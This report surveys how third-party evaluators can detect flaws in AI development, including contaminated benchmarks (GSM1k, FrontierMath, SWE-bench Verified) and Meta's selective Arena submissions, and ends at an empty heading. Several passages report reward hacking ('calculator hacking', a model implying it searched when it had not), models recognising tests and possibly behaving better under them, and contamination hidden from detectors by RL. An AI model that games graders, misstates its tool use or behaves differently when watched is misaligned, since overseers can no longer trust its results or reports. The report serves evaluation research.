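# How far third-party evaluations of AI results can detect problems in the development process

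## What outside evaluators test and what a process review examines

A third-party evaluation of an AI system is an assessment by people who neither built the system nor work for its developer. Regulators, customers and developers use these assessments to decide how far to rely on a company's claims about its models. A result claim describes what the finished model does, and a process claim describes how the company made it. Suppose a developer announces that its new model answers 90% of the questions in a mathematics test correctly, and that none of those questions were in the model's training data. The 90% figure is a result claim, and anyone who can put the questions to the model can check it. The statement about the training data is a process claim, which no one can settle just by repeating the test.

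The statement about the training data matters because it changes what the 90% means. A model that saw the questions during training may get nine in ten of them right, and the developer's count would be honest. But that score would be weak evidence of how well the model does on mathematics it has not seen.

### Where faults can enter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through much the same stages at every company. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of text. If that text includes questions from a test whose results the developer later reports, the training data are contaminated. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of how it should answer. People write or rate many of these examples,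 and if they are an unrepresentative group, the model can pick up their biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model (the grader) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader's scores only approximate what the developer wants, so training can reinforce behaviour that scores well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's chatbot models, called "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

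During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later picks one to release. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good and differ on some test only by luck. A developer who releases the top scorer and quotes its score overstates what the model can do, even though the score is reported accurately. Testing can also go wrong, such as when the test set-up differs from the product people will use. A company can also leave the runs that went badly out of its report.

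### Why a good score leaves the process open

Many different processes can produce the same score, so a score alone cannot show which process was used. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared versions of production-grade systems for photographs, medical images, language and health records. The versions differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They did about equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data but set aside for testing. Their results differed on stress tests, which probe for particular weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with similar held-out scores.

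Some faults are even harder to detect because the test data has the same flaw as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite an image classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. If the test images also contain the ink, relying on it raises the classifier's score. The problem appears when the classifier is used on unmarked skin, where a diagnostic tool would be useful.

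A fault of that sort should appear in every model trained on the same pictures, whereas a fault from underspecification varies from one training run to the next. Someone who can retrain the model can therefore tell the two apart, but an outsider with only one finished copy cannot.

### How many samples it takes to catch a rare flaw

A flaw may also act only on inputs that nobody tries. Say it shows on a fraction *p* of inputs, and an evaluator draws *n* inputs at random. Each draw misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

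1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random samples at failure rate *p*, falls to 0.05. Since (1 − *p*)^*n* is never larger than e^(−*pn*), a sample of ln(20)/*p*, or about 3/*p*, is enough. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a flaw that shows once in 1,000 inputs first appears after 1,000 queries on average, and that 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once and 4,606 give 99%. Conversely, an evaluator who has seen no failure in 1,000 random tries can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

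That gives little assurance about a widely used chatbot. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test of 1 million conversations will probably miss. By the formula, the chance of catching it is a little under 10%. A model that handles a billion conversations would fail this way about 100 times.

All of this assumes that the evaluator recognises the flaw on seeing it. If the evaluator recognises only a fraction *s* of cases, the sample has to grow to about 3/(*ps*), so an evaluator who catches half the cases needs a sample twice as large. If *s* is zero, no sample is large enough, and with process flaws *s* is often close to zero. For example, a correct answer that a model has memorised looks exactly like one it has worked out. Calculator hacking, a milder case, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations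 with GPT-5.4, a later model, so a random sample of about 8,500 conversations would very probably contain an instance. But an evaluator who saw only the replies, and no record of the tool use, might read all 8,500 without noticing it.

The formula also supposes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will meet in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. To see how bad this can get, let ε be the frequency of the troublesome inputs in testing and δ their frequency in use, and let *L* be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between troublesome and ordinary inputs. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on the troublesome inputs. After *m* random test queries, any method of estimating the harm in use will be wrong, for at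 least one of the two models, by an average of at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

If ε is one in a million, δ is one half, *L* is 1 and *m* is 10,000, the true difference in harm between the models is 0.5, and the error is at least 0.12 under the bound. This is a worst case because it requires an unsafe model that shows no sign of its flaw on ordinary inputs, and real flaws often show some.

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, which further complicates the mismatch between the two. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of standard tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a large sample of test results will misrepresent how it behaves in use.

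Their remedy is to take real conversations with an earlier model, cut the last reply, and have the new model write it instead. An automated audit of such material would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, though Williams and colleagues established this only afterwards, and for one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, about a twentieth of the true rate. They traced most of that error to differences between their test environment and the live product, a flaw in their own testing that they could find because they had data from both environments. Outsiders can run a rougher version on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for OpenAI's private data.

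An evaluator who already knows what to look for can also do better than the 3/*p* rule. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour with as few as 200 queries, using only the model's replies. It breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To estimate how often a model gives far too long a reply, for example, the evaluator keeps the prompts that gave the longest tenth of replies, varies them, discards any variation whose reply falls below that cutoff, and then repeats the process with a higher cutoff. If a tenth of the sample passes the cutoff in each of three rounds, the final event has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the worst queries in a small test to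 predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

Both techniques are real improvements, but neither provides evidence about which step of training produced the behaviour. The method of Eshra and colleagues also requires behaviour that varies by degree, and its probabilities apply to an artificial mix of prompts, so they do not estimate how often users will meet the problem.

### What evaluators may see

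The usual terms for access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper takes black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access or, more plainly, process access.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Run test sets; search for inputs that make the model fail |
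| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Guide that search with the probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the values the model computes on the way to an answer), gradients (how its output shifts with small changes) and the ability to fine-tune | Compute stronger attacks; study internal mechanisms; retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
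| Process (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Review data and methods; trace a problem to its source |

Process access differs in kind from white-box access. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, an evaluator who has all of a model's weights and nothing else cannot review the training data or methods. The weights are the result of training and contain no record of how it was carried out.

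White-box access does improve the evidence for result claims. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with white-box access can check whether the model's activations differ between users who have said they are conservative and those who have said they are liberal. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from the activations, the model has no basis for political pandering, which is better evidence than any number of clean transcripts. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box tests can only establish that problems exist, while white-box and process access can give a clearer diagnosis.

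Testing a model can also give evidence about how it was developed. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists several techniques for this. With grey-box access, membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Patterns in the gradients can point to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Such methods can cast doubt on a claim about the process, but they only support inferences, while someone with the training data could check directly whether it contains the text.

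In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about the model, and time, which are often grouped together as "access". Deeper access to the model gives evaluators a wider choice of tests. Information helps them target those tests and check the company's statements. For example, evaluators can learn from full internal reports that a company published results only for the version with its safeguards on. Time lets evaluators design new tests and repeat failed ones, and Charnock and colleagues think three weeks or less is usually too short for this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

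Evaluators need model access, information and time, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training set but only black-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, and one with only a week could make little use of a thousand pages of documentation. Charnock and colleagues combine the three into levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). For training data, AL1 calls for roughly a list of the topics and sources the company left out, the sensitive topics it included, and the areas that fine-tuning covered. As of January 2026, they knew of no leading company that had disclosed more than this about its training data.

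That would not be enough to check the claim about the mathematics test. An evaluator would want what Charnock and colleagues call controlled querying of datasets, which they count as comprehensive disclosure. Their scheme is designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so although it mentions details of later training in general terms, it does not list graders or training logs. An evaluator could have everything in AL3 and still lack the material needed to find a faulty reward.

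### Inside and outside reviewers

A developer's own staff can have all of this material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply. Tlaie and Farrell counter that organisational bias and commercial priorities often constrain internal reviews. Both are right, but internal access helps less than it seems to, because staff who can examine everything still have to think of what to check. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had not captured, and that it paused access as a result.

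Outside assessors also vary in how independent they are. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment that never depends on their findings, and some decline it. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish.

In an independent test, outside evaluators use their own methods and reach their own finding about the model. In a methodology review, they examine the design of the developer's tests and ask whether the tests measure what they should. The Frontier Model Forum mentions "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into practice systems. A reviewer would ask whether success shows real offensive skill or just skill at solving puzzles. OpenAI uses both forms and a third, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and rate its help.

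OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, OpenAI itself fine-tuned it to be harmful. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and changed its fine-tuning procedure in response to some of their recommendations.

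An independent test can contradict a developer's result even if the assessor never learns how the developer got it. A methodology review can expose a badly designed test even when everyone has run it correctly, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that it cannot catch errors that emerge only when the test runs. Replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's own tests, can catch those errors. The Forum also describes a holistic review, which follows the developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, but this relies on documents, which describe the system as its designers intended it.

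As the Forum and OpenAI describe it, a methodology review covers the testing stage and the conclusions drawn from it, not the whole development process. Even with gpt-oss, the training that outsiders examined was OpenAI's simulated attack on the model, not the training that produced the model. Some proposals go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also discusses how much assurance audits can give, calls for outside audits of a developer's practices, with deep access to non-public information. The safety organisation Apollo Research has proposed assessments of training runs.

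### Detection and diagnosis

Detecting a problem means noticing that something is wrong, while diagnosing it means finding out which step of development caused it. A transcript that includes the model's tool use is enough to detect calculator hacking, since it shows the model entering a sum into the browser and then implying that it had searched. To learn why training had favoured this behaviour, someone would need the grader and the scores it gave.

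Four questions distinguish outside evaluation from process review in any particular case: what went wrong in the process, who noticed first, what access they needed to notice it, and what further access was needed to find the cause. Noticing a fault can take much less access than finding its cause. For example, a person with only a chat window may be the first to notice a fault whose cause lies in code that only the developer's staff can read.

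## Contaminated benchmark scores: GSM1k, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

Of all the flaws in the development process, outsiders are best placed to test for contamination of the training data. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are public, so an evaluator who suspects contamination usually has the suspect text already, whereas one who suspects a faulty reward has no copy of it to examine. The evaluator can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops, check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the test file in its published order, or try to get the model to reproduce answers it should not know.

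### Fresh questions: GSM1k

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models answered over 95% of its test questions correctly, and many researchers suspected that the questions had leaked into training data. To test this, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which no model could have seen (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

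If the GSM1k problems were harder than those in GSM8k, every model would do worse on them and the drop would not be evidence of contamination, so the team spent most of its effort matching the difficulty. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took a certain number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from it. This and a final quality audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, since models do worse with large numbers.

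Three checks suggest that GSM1k matches GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, a group of 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both sets.

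The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that gets 80% right, the difference between its scores on GSM1k's 1,205 questions and GSM8k's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a 2-point gap in one model but is very unlikely to explain an 8-point gap. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on patterns across model families than on any single model's result.

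All this required only black-box access, but finding the cause of a gap would require much more. Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, on the theory that models assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models with larger gaps tended to assign the text a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One exception was a version of Mistral trained with RL for mathematics, which had one of the largest gaps but assigned GSM8k a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model had passed on information about the correct reasoning steps, even if the problems themselves were never in the data. The Llemma models, whose training data is public, had trained on a few GSM8k problems but showed almost no gap.

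A model that scores lower on fresh questions than on the benchmark wasn't necessarily trained on the benchmark questions. Its developer may have collected training data that resembles the benchmark, or picked the checkpoint that did best on it (the Llama 4 case, discussed later, concerns choosing the best of many versions). The lack of a gap doesn't show that the training data was clean, either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can see the test questions in training and still do equally well on new ones. Fresh questions can therefore test the result claim that the score is a fair measure of ability, but not the process claim that the benchmark questions were absent from the training data.

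### The shuffle test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests directly whether a model was trained on a benchmark. The questions in most benchmarks come in no particular order, so a model that has never seen the file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than any other. If the model was trained on the file, it may have memorised the order along with the questions.

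The evaluator joins the questions together in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. The evaluator then shuffles the questions *m* times, records the probability of each shuffled version, and counts the number *k* of shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. The p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Suppose the published order beats all 99 shuffles. Then *k* is 0 and *p* is 1/100. If the model had not been trained on the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 100. If four shuffles had beaten it, *p* would be 5/100.

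With 99 shuffles, *p* can never be lower than 1/100, however thoroughly the model has memorised the file. An auditor who checks a hundred clean benchmarks at that threshold should therefore expect about one false alarm. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting the file into, say, 50 blocks and shuffling the questions only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain.

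To measure the method's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, some included once and some up to 100 times. For every set that appeared at least ten times, the block version gave a p-value below one in 10 billion, while the simple version gave 0.009, close to the lowest value it can produce. Neither version detected any of the three sets that appeared only once, and detection became reliable at around four copies.

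The test needs the probabilities a model assigns to text supplied by the evaluator, so it cannot run on a product that returns only replies. Casper and colleagues would call this grey-box access, although the paper's title says "black box". The test also detects only verbatim copies in the original order. It would miss a paraphrased test set, or training data that included the Wikipedia articles behind the questions but not the questions themselves. It can also give false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, because the test flagged them even in models that could not have trained on them.

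The test showed little sign of contamination in well-known open models. For Mistral-7B on GSM8k, the p-value was 0.507, far from statistically significant. Yet Zhang and colleagues later tested models on new questions and found inflated GSM8k scores for every Mistral model except the largest. The two results are compatible, because Mistral's training data may have included GSM8k once or twice, or in reworded form, or it may have included only similar problems. An outsider with both results cannot tell which of these happened.

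### How well detectors work on newer models

Researchers have since built many other detectors, most of which also rely on probabilities. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three of them on 25 models. The detectors were right in 201 (60%) of the 335 checks where the correct answer was known.

One detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar questions that were certainly not in the model's training data. It worked well when the two sets were closely matched. But it also wrongly identified all three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, as having trained on certain parts of MMLU and of the reading test DROP, probably because the suspect and comparison questions differed in style or difficulty. The GSM1k team worked hard to avoid such differences, but an auditor working with an existing benchmark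 often cannot.

The detectors also had trouble telling which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. None of the three, for example, could reliably distinguish training on GSM8k's training portion, which is normal practice, from training on its test portion, which is contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that disclosing the training data remains the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is uncontaminated, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

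Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by fine-tuning it on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for the same model after clean fine-tuning. The contamination was detectable at that stage. Given one question the model had trained on and one it had not, the best of ten detectors would rank them correctly 89% of the time, but that detector assumes some knowledge of the training data. Several detectors that need no such knowledge would do so about 73% of the time.

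Wang and colleagues then trained the contaminated model further with RL, using only clean questions. The detectors got worse the longer this training went on, but the model kept much of the benefit of contamination, scoring 45.6% against 40.5% for one that had been clean throughout. They trace the detectors' decline to a part of the training formula, common to many RL methods, that limits how much each update can change the model. When they instead contaminated a finished reasoning model as the last step, almost every detector did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so its confidence on seen and unseen questions no longer differed much.

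Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer could cheat this way and leave few traces. An honest developer could also unknowingly hide accidental contamination, since RL after fine-tuning is a normal way to build a reasoning model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that leading probability-based detectors are good at finding verbatim copies but lose accuracy on paraphrases. A positive result from one of these tests can still be strong evidence of contamination if the comparison is sound, but a negative result on a current reasoning model is very weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

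### FrontierMath: when the developer has the answers

Benchmark developers can keep questions out of training data by not publishing them. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced its o3 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said o3 could solve over 25% of the problems with a large amount of computing, while every other available model solved less than 2%.

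Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that this was a mistake. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

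No one has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The known fault was in the testing arrangements. OpenAI announced a record score on a test to which it held most of the answers, and readers of the score did not know the terms. This came to light because the parties disclosed it, and testing o3 could not have revealed it.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%. There are ordinary explanations for the drop from OpenAI's 25%, though many people took it as a sign that the first figure was false. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the 25% came from a version that used more computing power than the released model, and that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model work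 for longer on each problem. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, and without the model version, settings and logs it could not determine which of these explanations were correct.

Contamination is a poor explanation for the gap. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems Epoch used, so a model that had memorised them should have done well in Epoch's test too. Contamination could have inflated both scores, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

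A held-out set is a better test, because a model that has trained on the solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer has than on the others. Epoch has since published this comparison for later OpenAI models. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and Epoch had held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), the reverse of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these figures for GPT-5.4 Pro:

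| Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but this is only partly reassuring. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. Training on the solutions could therefore have added 10 points to the score on the other problems without being detected. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier than the rest, which could hide a real advantage on the rest. An evaluator could correct for this by also testing models from companies that have neither set of problems, and checking whether OpenAI's models do unusually well on the set OpenAI owns.

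The economist Paul Romer objected to the original plan for a different reason. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would still get the statements of the held-out problems. A company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or train on similar ones. The objection still applies to Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has every statement, but not to the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch held back completely.

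A model can sometimes use published work to solve an unpublished problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that contained much of the solution and that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch's newest test avoids this by using open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI reports that, as of late October 2026, 17 of them had been solved since it chose them, all after the latest knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training data ends) of any model it had tested. If the cutoff dates are right, the answers could not have been in the training data. However, those dates are process claims that Epoch takes from the developers.

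The o3 figures are now mainly of historical interest. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access to the solutions. Those scores are on a corrected version of the benchmark. Epoch had earlier allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revision that addressed errors in 42%. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination but also means fewer people can spot its mistakes.

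### SWE-bench Verified: getting a model to recite the answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, writes its own fix, and passes if the code then passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had checked the tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

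Faulty tests were part of the problem. OpenAI took 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, a fix for one task from the project pylint could pass only if it created a function called `get_annotation`, a name not mentioned in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not mentioned in the report.

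About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore close to impossible for a model working only from the report. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Finding these faults took many hours of skilled work but required no access to any model, since the tasks and tests are public.

The faulty tests also helped expose contamination, because a model that passes an almost impossible test may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An outsider who saw only the finished fix could have suspected contamination, but the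 reasoning text showed where the name had come from.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically, in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original human fix, and had it question the tested model for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. After each turn, a separate model judged how much specific information the tested model had revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. Staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

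All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes from memory, though some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact corrected line of code and its position in the file, which is hard to explain without exposure to the fix. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, which reveals half of the fix. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, as the real fix does, which suggests memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from the astronomy project Astropy word for word, but they were lines that the fix deleted. Any model attempting the task would see them in the old code, so they are weaker evidence that Claude had seen the solution.

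This method needs only black-box access and a copy of the answers. OpenAI used it as an outside evaluator of Claude and Gemini. The method can detect contamination but can't rule it out, because a model that fails to recite a fix may still have trained on it and may still benefit. It also doesn't measure how much the score is inflated. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. An evaluator would have to write new tasks of matched difficulty to estimate that, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic.

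The contamination probably occurred because the projects and their fixes are public and many developers train on such code. Someone would have to search the training data to find out which copies got in and why the filters missed them. OpenAI could do this for its own model, but the evidence it published, even for GPT-5.2, comes from what the models wrote.

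## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private versions

Selective reporting, in which a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, leaves no trace in the winning model, unlike contamination, which can show up when a model recites test answers it trained on. Outsiders got a rare view of selective reporting in early 2025, when Meta was testing its upcoming Llama 4 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots.

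### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to the site, which now calls itself Arena, types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A plain count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. The site instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every model's strength at once from the record of who beat whom. A model with score *A* should beat a model with score *B* with probability

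1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it has some error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error at about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes between evenly matched models, or 10 points after about 1,200 votes. The site's official ranks allow for this error, but companies can advertise the score itself.

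### The version that Meta did not release

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta wrote in the announcement that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison at first reported this as Maverick's own rank. He then added a correction in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, explaining that he had missed the words "experimental chat version" and that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released.

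The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, wrote that many people had found Llama 4 drastically different on the Arena than on other services, even when they followed Meta's recommended setup instructions. Anyone who could chat with both versions could notice the difference in their answers, and the explanation was in Meta's own announcement.

The site's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of its battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). They also tested the released version, which was in 32nd place by 11 April, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned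 the experimental version for "conversationality". Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said in The Verge's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was leaving Meta, later gave a harsher account. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Users could show that the two models differed, but evidence about why Meta had submitted a special one had to come from inside Meta.

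### How outsiders counted the private versions

Meta had other unreleased models on the site besides the experimental Maverick. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, had been looking into private testing for months. In November 2024 they asked the operators why one of Cohere's models appeared in so few battles. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some companies were testing several private versions at once.

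The operators removed private battles from the site's published data, so the data could not be used to measure how common this practice was. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that used the site as a visitor would, collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked the models who they were. Unreleased models appear under codenames, so each answer linked a codename to a company. For example, a model called "kronus" answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

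"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 codenames on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 of Meta's appeared only on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. Asking models who made them can produce errors, since some answer wrongly. Models under six codenames claimed to be from OpenAI or Google but belonged to the Arena's own research. The method can also miss models, and those under 14 codenames never gave a usable answer. But the Arena's operators, who know the true number, disputed several of the paper's claims and not this one.

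The script could not collect the private scores, and nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows whether 1417 was the highest of the 27, or how many of the 27 were candidates for the same place. To find out, an evaluator would need the list of versions, their scores and Meta's reasons for its choice. Outsiders could count the versions only because Meta tested them on a public website. A company also selects for a good score when it compares versions in-house, or keeps repairing a model during training until it passes a test, but then there is no public data for outsiders to scrape.

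### What the best of 27 gains from luck

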